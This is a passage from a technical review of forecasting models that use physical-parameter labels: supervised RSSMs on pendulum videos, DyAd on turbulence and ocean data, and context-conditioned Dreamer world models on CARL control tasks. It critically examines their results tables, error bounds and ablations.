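Hafner and colleagues include a deterministic part because a purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information when every step adds fresh noise. Such a model could in principle learn to set the noise to zero for some variables, but training may not find that solution. They include a stochastic part because a purely deterministic model can represent only one future. In their tests, agents did worse without the deterministic part and did not learn at all without the stochastic one. Images influence h_t only through the random draws, so the network has no noise-free path from input to output.

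Training maximises

Σ_t { E_q[log p(o_t | h_t, s_t)] − KL(q(s_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(s_t | h_t)) }

This resembles the VAE's objective, but the prior is the model's forecast p(s_t | h_t) rather than a fixed distribution. Reducing the KL term therefore trains the model to predict its next latent variables before it receives the next image, but only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues point out that when a model's capacity is limited, the model that best predicts one step ahead is generally not the one that best predicts many steps ahead.

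The RSSM encodes only real frames, whereas the VAE re-encoded its own predictions during a rollout. After the last real frame, the RSSM steps forward in latent space, so h_t and s_t must retain whatever it has inferred about the pendulum until the end of the forecast.

### Adding the labels

Fotiadis and colleagues subtract a third term at every time step,

δ E_q ‖ξ̂ − s_t^(1:4)‖

where s_t^(1:4) stands for the first four stochastic latent variables and ξ̂ for four labels, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the training range. (The printed formula adds this term, which is the same sign error as in the VAE objective.) In preliminary runs this Euclidean distance worked better than absolute error or cross-entropy.

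The four labels are the pendulum's length, gravity, the initial angle and the initial angular velocity. Length and gravity are domain parameters in the ordinary sense. The initial angle and velocity describe how the episode began. Because the label term applies at every step, the latent variables must still encode them a hundred frames later, when the current angle and velocity are different. The remaining stochastic variables and h_t must encode the current state.

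This extra memory could improve long forecasts by itself. Without friction, a pendulum's energy never changes, and apart from a constant factor it equals

½ω₀² + (g/ℓ)(1 − cos θ₀)

The four labels fix this quantity, which determines how high the pendulum swings. A model that retains all four has enough information to keep the swing from slowly growing or shrinking during a rollout. The paper does not report results for models trained with only the length and gravity labels, or with only the initial-condition labels. Both would be needed to determine how much of any gain comes from the domain parameters.

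The label term also applies to the earliest frames, before the encoder has enough information to infer the correct values. One frame shows the rod's length and the angle, but not the velocity or gravity. With so little evidence, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is near the middle of the training range. Training thus rewards the encoder for predicting average values when it is uncertain, and the image models that Schott and colleagues tested also erred toward the average on unfamiliar values.

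The labels affect the latent variables in a rollout only indirectly. They shape the encoder's distribution q, and the KL term trains the forecast p to match q, so p should learn to carry the four values forward unchanged. However, Hafner and colleagues waive the KL penalty whenever the divergence is below 3 nats (the unit for a KL divergence in natural logarithms). If the forecast for one variable has the right spread but its mean is off by one standard deviation, the divergence is half a nat. All four labelled variables could be off by that much at once, for a total of 2 nats, and incur no penalty as long as the other variables contributed less than 1. If the supervised model keeps this allowance, its labelled variables may drift over hundreds of steps.

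The labels also do not stop h_t from separately encoding the length or gravity. The disentanglement scores and correlations in the 2023 paper cover only the VAEs, so there is no direct evidence that the labelled latent variables in the video model track their parameters, inside or outside the training range.

### Videos, training and selection

The video frames are 64 × 64 pixels and 0.05 seconds apart. Training episodes have gravity between 8 and 12 m/s² and pendulum lengths between 1.20 and 1.40 metres. In every dataset, the pendulum starts at an angle between 30° and 170°, with an angular velocity between −2 and 2 radians per second. If the parameters are independent and uniform, the bob has enough energy to go over the top in roughly 9% of training episodes. Close to that threshold, a slight error can change whether the predicted pendulum swings back or goes over the top.

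The models trained on sequences of 50 or 100 frames (2.5 or 5 seconds). In testing, they received 50 frames and then predicted the next 800 (40 seconds). That is 15 to 20 full swings if the swings are small, and fewer if they are large.

Fotiadis and colleagues trained 24 plain RSSMs and 24 supervised ones. The plain models used eight combinations of settings, with three random seeds each. The supervised models used the same eight combinations, each with three values of the label weight δ (0.01, 0.1 and 1) and one seed per value. From each group, the researchers kept the model with the highest average structural similarity (SSIM) on validation videos. SSIM compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical.

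The comparison is therefore between one network of each kind, and the scores have no error bars. The supervised group had more settings to choose from, while the plain group had more seeds, and it's hard to say which helps more. Publishing the spread of scores across the plain model's three seeds would at least show how much they can differ by chance.

### Forecast quality over 800 frames

The table gives the scores at exactly 800 steps. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error, and higher is better. LPIPS compares a trained image network's responses to the predicted and true frames, and lower is better. The LPIPS scores and the CNN-VAE, a simpler video model, appear only in the October 2021 preprint by Fotiadis and colleagues.

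| Model | SSIM: test | Easy | Hard | PSNR (dB): test | Easy | Hard | LPIPS: test | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.783 | 13.36 | 12.71 | 12.26 | 0.227 | 0.246 | 0.252 |
| Supervised RSSM | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 14.16 | 13.82 | 12.90 | 0.192 | 0.206 | 0.233 |
| CNN-VAE | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.784 | 12.67 | 12.41 | 12.36 | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.250 |
| Supervised CNN-VAE | 0.789 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 12.76 | 12.46 | 12.53 | 0.241 | 0.254 | 0.242 |

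The supervised RSSM has the best score in every column. Its PSNR lead over the plain RSSM means its squared pixel error is about 17% lower on the test set, 23% lower on OOD-Easy and 14% lower on OOD-Hard. The gains in SSIM and LPIPS are also largest on OOD-Easy and smallest on OOD-Hard.

The supervised RSSM loses more than the plain one on all three measures from the test set to OOD-Hard. Its SSIM falls by 0.019, compared with 0.012 for the plain model. It loses less than the plain one from the test set to OOD-Easy. The supervised VAE showed a similar pattern on pendulum states.

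Even a badly wrong forecast can score an SSIM near 0.8, because most of each frame is background that never changes. The CNN-VAE, which compresses each frame to a few numbers and forecasts those with a small VAE, is clearly the weaker model at shorter range, so its scores serve as a rough floor. By step 800 the plain RSSM scores nearly as low, and on OOD-Hard its SSIM and PSNR are slightly lower than the CNN-VAE's. Even the supervised RSSM leads the plain CNN-VAE in SSIM by only 0.010 on OOD-Hard, compared with 0.026 on the test set, perhaps simply because all the forecasts are close to useless by then.

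(Supervision helped the CNN-VAE most on OOD-Hard, by all three measures. That is the pattern one would hope for, but the SSIM gain is only 0.004, and the 2023 paper leaves the model out.)

In the 2023 paper, Fotiadis and colleagues report that the plain RSSM has a higher SSIM than the supervised one early in the forecast, but that the supervised one overtakes it after about 350 steps (17.5 seconds) on all three datasets. On OOD-Hard, the two are almost equal until then. The preprint gives the same scores at step 800 but places the crossover at about 400 steps on the test set, 350 on OOD-Easy and 250 on OOD-Hard.

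The team suggests that supervision reduces overfitting to the short training sequences, which would explain the better late forecasts. They also suggest that it reduces overfitting to the training parameters, which would explain why the early gap narrows on the OOD sets. Both explanations are consistent with labels acting as a regulariser, and neither requires the model to reuse a law of motion. But the comparison uses only one network of each kind, so the crossover might have little to do with labels. Two plain RSSMs with different settings could cross in the same way if one were better at short range and the other at long range.

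Fotiadis and colleagues describe their baseline, the RSSM, as state of the art for long-term prediction, but the paper they cite, *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (2021), introduces a successor designed for longer videos. On videos of people walking, the RSSM predicted accurately for 20 frames and then produced plausible frames that had lost the long-term pattern. The successor updates some latent variables less often, so that they can hold information shared by many frames. On a navigation task in the game Minecraft, it stayed accurate for over 400 frames, while earlier models failed by about 150. A pendulum's length never changes, so slow latent variables might be able to hold it without supervision. Comparing the supervised RSSM with a clockwork model would show whether the long-range gain requires labels or only latent variables that change slowly.

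### The ratio of gravity to length

The state experiments vary only the pendulum's length. The videos also vary gravity, so the ratio g/ℓ, which governs the motion, depends on how the two change together. The last two columns below follow from the paper's published ranges but do not appear in the paper.

| Dataset | g (m/s²) | ℓ (metres) | g/ℓ | Period of small swings (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
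| Training, validation and test | 8.0–12.0 | 1.20–1.40 | 5.7–10.0 | 1.99–2.63 |
| OOD-Easy | 12.0–12.5 | 1.40–1.45 | 8.3–8.9 | 2.10–2.18 |
| OOD-Hard | 12.5–13.0 | 1.45–1.50 | 8.3–9.0 | 2.10–2.18 |

Both OOD sets raise gravity and length together, and the two changes nearly cancel in the ratio of gravity to length. Every ratio in the OOD sets lies well inside the training range. If gravity and length are independent and uniform in training, nearly a fifth of the training episodes have a ratio in the same narrow band. The initial angles and velocities come from the same distribution in every set, so for any OOD video there could be a training video where the pendulum has exactly the same angle at every moment.

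(The preprint says that gravity and length are "extended to" the higher values, which could mean wider ranges starting at the training minimum. The 2023 paper gives the separate ranges in the table and says that they don't overlap with training. Even on the wider reading, most OOD episodes would have a familiar ratio.)

The pendulum does look different in the OOD sets. If the frame is just large enough for the longest pendulum to turn a full circle, a metre covers about 21 pixels, and the rods in OOD-Hard are one to two pixels longer than the longest rod in training. SSIM and PSNR penalise a rod of the wrong length as well as a rod at the wrong angle. The drop in scores on the OOD sets could therefore come partly from drawing the pendulum badly and partly from its faster motion, since the OOD pendulums swing about 6% faster than the training average and go through more cycles in 800 steps.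 Measuring the angle in each predicted frame would separate timing errors from drawing errors.

The correct labels in OOD-Hard are also new, with gravity between 1.125 and 1.25 and length between 1.25 and 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the encoder has to extrapolate to produce them. Failing to extrapolate is the greatest threat to the method, but this test would barely detect it because the forecast would hardly get worse. If the encoder gets stuck at the training maximum for both, with g = 12 and ℓ = 1.4, the ratio g/ℓ is 8.57, close to the middle of both OOD sets. The predicted period would then be off by about 2% at worst, and usually by less than 1%.

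It may even put the supervised model at a disadvantage. A plain RSSM can encode the pendulum's frequency as a single number, which in these videos is always within the training range. The supervised RSSM must also represent gravity and length separately, and both are outside their training ranges. If its forecast relies on those two variables, it has to derive the frequency from two extrapolated values. This could be one reason for the smaller gain on OOD-Hard, though h_t may encode the frequency in the supervised model too.

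The scores at step 800 are modest evidence that supervision helps a model keep forecasting familiar motion when the pendulum looks slightly different. They are not evidence that the model can apply a law of motion to an unfamiliar frequency. The state experiments test that better, because their OOD pendulums have periods slightly outside the training range.

A stronger video test would move gravity and length in opposite directions. Gravity between 12.5 and 13 with lengths between 1.10 and 1.15 metres gives ratios from 10.9 to 11.8, all above the training maximum of 10. If the encoder's estimates cannot go beyond the training range, it would infer a ratio of 10, and the predicted periods would be 4% to 9% too long. The error would reach half a cycle after roughly 6 to 12 swings. Other researchers could run this test because the *sd vae* repository includes code to generate the videos and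 train both models.

### Water waves

A pendulum is a simple system with one moving part, even though a video of it is complicated. In his 2025 thesis, Fotiadis extended supervision to a complicated system, shallow-water waves governed by the Saint-Venant equations. The state of this system consists of the water's height and flow at every point on the surface. The forecasting models were U-Nets, which compress an image in stages and then build up the output, using fine detail passed across from each compression stage.

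The results were mixed. The abstract in Imperial College London's repository mentions better robustness but also a slight fall in short-term accuracy in some of the high-dimensional cases. The early losses of the supervised RSSM are an example. In a longer, more cautious abstract of the same thesis, Fotiadis writes that supervision "may offer benefits in improving model robustness", that its effect depends on the system and the kind of observation, and that its potential and limits need further research.

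## A separately trained parameter encoder for turbulent flow and ocean data

In 2021, before Fotiadis's thesis, Wang and colleagues used parameter labels to forecast turbulent flow and ocean data with the Dynamic Adaptation Network (DyAd), which they published at NeurIPS in 2022. Unlike the supervised VAE, DyAd has separate networks for inferring parameters and for forecasting, so it is easier to see what each network contributes.

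### Training the encoder

DyAd's encoder takes in a short clip of a flow and outputs a list of numbers z, the code. A linear layer turns the code into an estimate ĉ = Wz + b of a label c, which can be a domain parameter or a stand-in computed from the data. Training minimises

J_enc = Σ ‖ĉ − c‖² + α Σ ‖z⁽ⁱ⁾ − z⁽ʲ⁾‖² + β Σ (‖z‖ − m)²

The first term matches the estimate to the label. The second penalises any difference between z⁽ⁱ⁾ and z⁽ʲ⁾, the codes of two clips of the same system at different times. The encoder's architecture also helps keep these codes similar. It applies the same filters at every position and time and then averages the results, so its output barely changes when the clip moves forward by a frame.

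The third term keeps the length of the code close to a positive constant m. Without it, training could shrink the second term just by scaling down the codes. For example, dividing every code by 10 and multiplying W by 10 makes the second term 100 times smaller but leaves ĉ unchanged. The codes would then shrink towards zero and give the predictor little usable information.

Fixing ‖z‖ at m also limits ĉ. With one label, ĉ must lie between b − m‖W‖ and b + m‖W‖. Training sets W and b, so this interval may extend well past the training range, but the supervised VAE's labelled latents have no such limit.

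Wang and colleagues call the result partial disentanglement. The code is meant to hold only what stays fixed over time, but it does not reserve a single latent variable for each parameter, and the label is a weighted sum of the whole code.

### Passing the code to the predictor

The predictor receives the code and the same clip. It is a convolutional network, which represents a flow as a stack of channels, each a map of some feature of the flow. The code enters through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a technique from image style transfer. AdaIN replaces each channel x_i with

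y_i = σ_i · (x_i − mean(x_i)) / sd(x_i) + μ_i

where a linear layer computes σ_i and μ_i from z.

The argument for this choice comes from the form of the equations. Leaving out pressure, the velocity u of a fluid obeys

∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u + ν∇²u + F

The viscosity ν multiplies one term, ∇²u, and the external force F is added to the rest. If one of the predictor's channels approximates ∇²u, then scaling that channel by a number that depends on z acts like multiplying by ν, and adding a constant acts like applying a uniform force. A network that receives z only as an extra input has to approximate the multiplication with weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. This approximation may be accurate inside the training range but poor outside it.

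The analogy is imperfect because AdaIN first removes the channel's own mean and standard deviation. A channel with the values −1, 0 and 1 gives the same output as one with −10, 0 and 10, whereas ν∇²u would be ten times larger in the second case. AdaIN therefore sets the size of a term regardless of the input's size, while the equation would multiply the term. The predictor has to get the flow's current strength another way, such as through connections that bypass the AdaIN layers.

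Wang and colleagues added a second layer, adaptive padding (AdaPad), for the edges of the frame. A convolution at the edge needs values from just outside the frame, and networks often use zeros. AdaPad computes these values from z, because inflow and outflow at the boundary may also be fixed properties of the system.

### Encoder error and predictor error

The error bound that Wang and colleagues prove builds on a simpler inequality:

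forecast error ≤ γ · ε_enc + ε_pred

Here ε_enc is the encoder's average error, and ε_pred is the predictor's average error when it receives the correct parameter. The constant γ is the predictor's sensitivity, the most its forecast can change per unit of change in the parameter. The proof compares the actual forecast with the one the same predictor would make from the correct parameter. The two forecasts differ by at most γ times the encoder's error, and the one made from the correct parameter differs from the truth by the predictor's error, so the total error is at most the sum of these two amounts.

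For example, the straight-line rule for a pendulum's period, which is exact at 1.0 and 1.5 metres, has a slope of γ = 0.90 seconds per metre. If the encoder estimates a 1.2-metre pendulum at 1.25 metres, the first term of the bound is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 seconds. The rule itself is off by 0.011 seconds at 1.2 metres, so the bound is 0.056 seconds. The real error is only 0.034 seconds, because the two errors have opposite signs.

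If a pendulum is 3 metres long but the encoder's estimate stops at 1.5 metres, the top of the training range, the first term is 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35 seconds, the second is 0.34 seconds, and the bound is 1.69 seconds. The real error is 1.02 seconds. Replacing the straight line with the exact formula would not reduce this error, because the two agree at 1.5 metres. Correcting the encoder would reduce it to 0.34 seconds.

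The terms also trade off against each other. If a predictor ignores the parameter, γ = 0 and encoder errors do not affect its forecasts, but ε_pred is large because the predictor makes the same forecast for systems that behave differently.

The full bound replaces both errors with quantities from the training data:

ε ≤ γ ε̂_enc + (1/K) Σ ε̂_k + E_c[W₁(μ_c, μ̄) + λ_c] + 2γR(G) + 2R(F) + s

- ε̂_enc is the encoder's training error, and ε̂_k is the predictor's error on the k-th of K training systems, given the correct parameter.
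- W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between data from a new system, μ_c, and the pooled training data, μ̄. Roughly, it measures how far one would have to move the first set of data to make it match the second.
- λ_c is the lowest combined error that any one predictor could reach on the new system and the training systems.
- R(G) and R(F) measure how flexible the encoder and predictor are, by how well they could fit random noise.
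- s stands for sampling terms that shrink as the amount of data grows.

The bound includes a penalty for distance from the training systems only for the predictor. For the encoder, the proof uses only the flexibility and sampling terms to get from training error to a bound on error over the whole domain. That step requires training data that represent the whole domain, which they don't when the domain includes parameters outside the training range. The bound would not reflect the stuck encoder's failure in the 3-metre example, since the encoder's error on training pendulums could be tiny.

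The bound also doesn't show that DyAd's design is better than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to determine whether two networks are better than one, or whether separate training is better than joint training, and they leave both questions to experiment.

### Turbulence, sea temperature and ocean currents

The turbulence data are simulated velocity fields on a 64 × 64 grid. Buoyancy takes 25 values, from 1 to 25, and each value counts as one system. The two ocean datasets, one of surface temperature and one of currents, come from the NEMO ocean model and cover 25 subregions of the Pacific from 2018 to 2020. The label for turbulence and currents is the mean vorticity (local rotation). For temperature, it is the subregion's mean temperature and the season.

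Wang and colleagues ran two tests. In the "future" test, the model forecasts later time steps of systems from the training set. In the "new" test, it forecasts systems kept out of training. These make up a fifth of the total, or five buoyancy values for turbulence and five subregions for the ocean data. The forecasts run for 20 steps on turbulence and 10 on the ocean data.

DyAd's predictor can be a ResNet or a U-Net, two common convolutional designs that also serve as baselines. The versions marked "-c" have an extra output layer that estimates the label, and are trained on the label and the forecast together. VarSepNet separates fixed from changing features without labels. Mod-wt mixes the weights of several modules to suit each input, and MAML retrains briefly on samples from the new systems. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), averaged over three runs.

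| Model | Turbulence: future | New | Sea temperature: future | New | Currents: future | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 9.44 | 9.65 |
| ResNet-c | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9.71 | 9.15 |
| U-Net | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
| U-Net-c | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 7.26 | 7.51 |
| VarSepNet | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 9.36 | 7.10 |
| Mod-wt | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 10.1 | 8.11 |
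| MAML | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| DyAd with ResNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 7.28 | 7.04 |
| DyAd with U-Net | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 7.38 | 7.46 |

One of the two DyAd versions has the lowest error in five of the six columns. In the sixth, future currents, U-Net-c's error is 0.02 lower, less than DyAd's variation between runs. Extra size doesn't explain the results, since DyAd with a ResNet has about a quarter fewer parameters than the plain ResNet.

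Blurring a forecast tends to lower its RMSE, so for currents Wang and colleagues also compared the energy spectrum, which shows how much of the motion is in large eddies and how much in small ones. A blurred forecast loses the small eddies, so its spectrum error is high. DyAd with a ResNet has a clearer advantage over U-Net-c on this measure than on RMSE, with an error of 0.58 against 0.94 on the future test and 0.54 against 0.87 on new subregions.

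Like the supervised VAE, DyAd usually helps less on new systems than on familiar ones. On turbulence, it cuts the ResNet's error by 55% on the future test but by 22% on new buoyancies, and the U-Net's by 37% and 13%. Of the six predictor-dataset pairs, only the ResNet on ocean currents shows a larger reduction on new systems. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the future test also involves a distribution shift. The plain ResNet does much worse on later stages of familiar flows than on new buoyancies, so the flows must change considerably over time.

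The new buoyancies are also a weak test of extrapolation. If Wang and colleagues chose the five values at random, on average about 4.5 of them would lie between training values and only about 0.5 would fall outside the training range.

### What the encoder adds

The ablations on turbulence remove or change one part of DyAd at a time.

| Version | Future | New |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 0.94 | 0.65 |
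| DyAd without its encoder | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Encoder trained on random labels | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Encoder trained on the label term only | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Label and time-invariance terms | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Encoder and predictor trained jointly | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Full DyAd, trained separately | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Much of the improvement on the future test comes from the predictor's architecture, which reduces the error from 0.94 to 0.63 without any encoder. Adding the encoder reduces it to 0.42. On new buoyancies, the encoder reduces the error more than the architecture does, but only from 0.60 to 0.51, or 15%.

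An encoder trained on random labels does slightly worse than no encoder, which is good evidence that the content of the code matters and that adding an auxiliary training target isn't enough to help. It is less clear how much of the content comes from the labels. The label term alone accounts for 0.04 of the 0.09 gain on new buoyancies, and the other two terms, which need no label values, account for the remaining 0.05. The ablations don't include an encoder trained on those two terms alone, which would show whether the labels are needed.

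The evidence for separate training is weak. Separate training beats joint training by 0.03 on both tests, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 over three runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported almost the same result for both methods on new buoyancies, 0.533 ± 0.017 for separate training and 0.536 ± 0.003 for joint training.

Wang and colleagues also credit separate training for DyAd's lead over ResNet-c and U-Net-c, which train jointly, but it made only a small difference in their own ablation. Jointly trained DyAd has an error of 0.54 on new buoyancies, much closer to full DyAd's 0.51 than to ResNet-c's 0.64. A likelier reason for the lead is that ResNet-c estimates the label at the very end, where the forecast can't use it.

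How the code enters the predictor made more difference than how the encoder was trained. Wang and colleagues tried five alternatives to AdaIN, such as appending the code to the input or adding it to the hidden layers. On new buoyancies their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, all worse than DyAd with no encoder. (The alternatives may also have lost AdaIN's normalisation, which could help by itself. Adding the code to a predictor that still normalised its channels would separate the two effects.)

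In another experiment, the predictor received a flow with a buoyancy of 15 while the encoder received flows with buoyancies of 5, 15 and 25. The forecasts became more turbulent as the buoyancy of the encoder's flow rose. This comes close to testing whether the predictor reuses a law, but the only results are pictures. To show that the predictor applies the right law, one would have to compare each forecast with a simulation that starts from the predictor's flow and uses the buoyancy of the encoder's flow.

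### How far a surrogate label can go

Wang and colleagues set the buoyancy in the simulator but trained the encoder on mean vorticity instead. They call this weak supervision and argue that it suits real data, where the true parameters are often unknown. Mean vorticity carries useful information, since the label term alone improved on having no encoder. None of the ablations used the true buoyancy for training, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using mean vorticity in its place.

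Mean vorticity can be a poor surrogate for buoyancy. Vorticity in a plane is ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y, where u and v are the two components of velocity, and it is positive for rotation in one direction and negative for the other. By Stokes' theorem, its average over a region depends only on the flow along the region's edge. Two flows with very different eddies inside can therefore have the same mean vorticity if opposite rotations cancel. Two buoyancies that produced the same mean vorticity would get the same label, and only the other terms of the loss could help tell them apart.

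A statistic based on squares avoids this cancellation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion*, compute a flow's energy and enstrophy (a sum of squared gradients) for each frame of a short clip. Their encoder takes these values as inputs, not as labels. The resulting codes correlate strongly with physical parameters such as the Reynolds number, which measures a flow's inertia relative to its viscosity.

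The ocean labels are further from being parameters than the turbulence labels are. A subregion's mean temperature is an average of the state itself, not a coefficient in the equations of motion. It can indicate the kind of region, which may be enough to improve the forecast. On new subregions, adding the label as an extra output (U-Net-c) cut the U-Net's temperature error from 0.63 to 0.45, and DyAd's error was only slightly lower, at 0.42. U-Net-c's forecast doesn't depend on the estimated label, so most of DyAd's gain over the plain U-Net looks like the effect of an ordinary regulariser. On turbulence, adding the label as an output made no difference to the U-Net's error on new buoyancies.

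A surrogate also rules out tests like the square-root check on a pendulum's period, because the equations don't predict the effect of doubling a subregion's mean temperature.

These labels also require someone to choose a quantity that reflects the relevant physics and to know which clips belong to the same system, in order to average over them. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) similarly describes DyAd's weak supervision as potentially impractical. It also says that AdaIN may degrade performance, although AdaIN easily beat the alternatives in DyAd's ablation.

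### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues compared DyAd with their method, DynaDiff, which generates all the weights of a small predictor from a short clip. The table shows RMSE on four simulated systems. The non-adaptive model is a single Fourier neural operator, a network designed for differential equations, trained on all the training environments.

| System | Non-adaptive: seen | Unseen | DyAd: seen | Unseen | DynaDiff: seen | Unseen |
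|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow past a cylinder | 0.124 | 0.159 | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Lambda–omega (reaction and diffusion) | 0.214 | 0.232 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| Navier–Stokes with varying force | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.064 |

DyAd does much worse than DynaDiff but clearly better than the non-adaptive model, and this time its advantage over the non-adaptive model is larger in unseen environments for all four systems. For flow past a cylinder, it reduces error by 23% in environments seen during training and by 41% in unseen ones. One would expect this from a model that infers the parameter and reuses a shared law.

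One reason for caution is that the unseen values probably lie mostly between the training values. In the lambda–omega system, for example, the parameter takes 51 values from 1.0 to 1.5, and 12 of them are in training. If those 12 were chosen at random, only about six of the other 39 would be outside the training range. DyAd also used a U-Net here, so its lead over the Fourier neural operator may be partly due to the architecture. Finally, Li and colleagues gave some of the competing methods the true environmental conditions. If DyAd was one of those methods, the results are better evidence about its predictor than about its encoder.

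DyAd did less well on ocean measurements. In *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models on Pacific sea surface temperatures from 1982–2019 and tested them on 2020–2021. They also tested the models on wave heights near La Jument, a French lighthouse. DyAd came third on both. Its squared error, divided by the squared size of the signal, was 0.587 for temperature and 0.0317 for wave height, compared with 0.512 and 0.0152 for the best model, iMOOE.

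iMOOE combines several networks, each meant to learn one term of the governing equation, and can take physical parameters as an extra input. For the temperature data no parameters were available, so the team filled that input with ones. The winning model thus had no estimate of the environment at all. The gap on temperature is small compared with the spread across test samples, about 0.24 for both models, but on waves DyAd's error was twice as large.

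## Feeding known parameters to the Dreamer agent

DyAd has to estimate its parameter from a clip of the flow, so its forecast errors combine errors in the estimate with errors in how the model uses it. Prasanna and colleagues eliminate estimation errors by giving their model the true parameter during both training and testing. Their contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM) modifies the RSSM in DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns its behaviour from experience simulated by its world model.

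DreamerV3 acts in an environment, trains an RSSM on the recorded episodes, and then trains an actor and a critic on rollouts from that RSSM. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. The rollouts in this study last 15 steps and contain no real observations after the starting point, so the actor can learn to cope with heavy gravity only if the rollouts simulate it.

### Three places for the parameter

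Prasanna and colleagues compare three designs, each trained on 100 parameter values drawn from the same range.

The hidden design is plain domain randomisation, which Liu and colleagues define as training across parameter variations without exposing the parameter to the policy. Gravity changes between episodes, and the RSSM has to infer the relevant information from the history in h_t. Roboticists usually randomise a simulator this way so that the range of training parameters will include the real robot's.

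The appended design adds the value to each observation, so the encoder becomes

s_t ~ q(s_t | h_t, o_t, ξ)

and no other part of the agent receives ξ. The encoder does not run during an imagined rollout, so the recurrent network has to copy gravity from step to step. If the copy degrades, the actor loses it too, because the actor receives only h_t and s_t.

The cRSSM supplies ξ at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ξ)

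o_t ~ p(o_t | h_t, s_t, ξ)

a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, s_t, ξ)

The reward predictor and the critic receive it as well. The latent state can therefore leave the constant out and hold only what changes.

Even when Dreamer receives the known parameters as input, nothing in the loss forces the encoder to leave them out of s_t. For example, an image of a cart and pole shows the pole's length, so the encoder can still include that length in s_t. The KL term barely penalises this second copy because the length is constant, and the model can predict it from h_t after a few frames.

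### Returns on CartPole and Walker

The tasks come from *CARL* (2021), a benchmark that lets researchers vary the physics of standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Walker, it makes a two-legged robot walk forward. The agent receives either images or a list of numerical features.

| Task | Parameter | Training range | Test values outside it |
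|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Gravity | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98–3.92 and 15.68–19.6 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.35–0.75 | 0.1–0.3 and 0.8–1.0 |
| Walker | Actuator strength | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.4 and 1.6–2.0 |

The most distant values lie beyond the training range by at least half its width, compared with at most a fifth in the state experiments of Fotiadis and colleagues.

Each design ran with ten random seeds, for 50,000 training steps on CartPole and 500,000 on Walker. The scores measure reward, not prediction error. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an expert, which is a Dreamer agent trained at the test value or the nearest available one. The table gives interquartile means, the averages of the middle half of the scores. In the "both" rows, the outside score comes from tests with both parameters out of range.

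| Task and observations | Parameter | Hidden: inside | Outside | Appended: inside | Outside | cRSSM: inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pixels | Gravity | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Pole length | 1.000 | 0.169 | 1.000 | 0.210 | 1.000 | 0.374 |
| | Both | 1.000 | 0.149 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 1.000 | 0.334 |
| Walker, features | Gravity | 0.967 | 0.764 | 0.966 | 0.769 | 0.985 | 0.806 |
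| | Actuator | 0.959 | 0.571 | 0.926 | 0.597 | 0.998 | 0.674 |
| | Both | 0.966 | 0.764 | 0.972 | 0.727 | 0.982 | 0.677 |
| Walker, pixels | Gravity | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.966 | 0.733 | 0.959 | 0.710 |
| | Actuator | 0.947 | 0.571 | 0.983 | 0.635 | 0.994 | 0.623 |
| | Both | 0.952 | 0.666 | 0.965 | 0.724 | 0.988 | 0.691 |

Outside the range, the cRSSM beats the hidden design in eight of the nine rows. It beats the appended design in only five, including all three CartPole rows but just two of the six Walker rows. The appended design does better in every Walker row with pixels.

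The largest gain, from 0.169 to 0.374 on pole length, suggests that conditioning helps the agent handle unfamiliar images. The gain probably has little to do with dynamics, because with numerical features instead of images, all three designs score at least 0.987 on the same unfamiliar poles, and even an agent trained at a single length scores 0.995. These agents balance unfamiliar poles easily but have difficulty recognising them in images.

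Walker with features is a better test of unfamiliar dynamics. When actuator strength varies, the cRSSM closes 95% of the hidden design's gap to the expert inside the training range, but only 24% of it outside. The proportion is larger inside the range in all six Walker rows. As with the supervised VAE, this pattern counts against simple reuse of one law. (The gaps inside the range are small, so their percentages are noisy.)

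The exception is the row where both parameters vary, in which the cRSSM scores 0.677 against 0.764 for the hidden design. The cRSSM was ahead after 100,000 training steps, at 0.447 against 0.401. The reversal could be due to chance, or the networks may have fitted the training values of ξ more closely as training went on.

The experiments also can't show how much of the gain comes from better forecasts and how much from better behaviour, because the cRSSM gives ξ to the actor and critic as well as the world model. A comparison with an agent that uses an ordinary RSSM and gives ξ only to the actor and critic would show how much comes from the forecasts.

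### When the parameter adds little information

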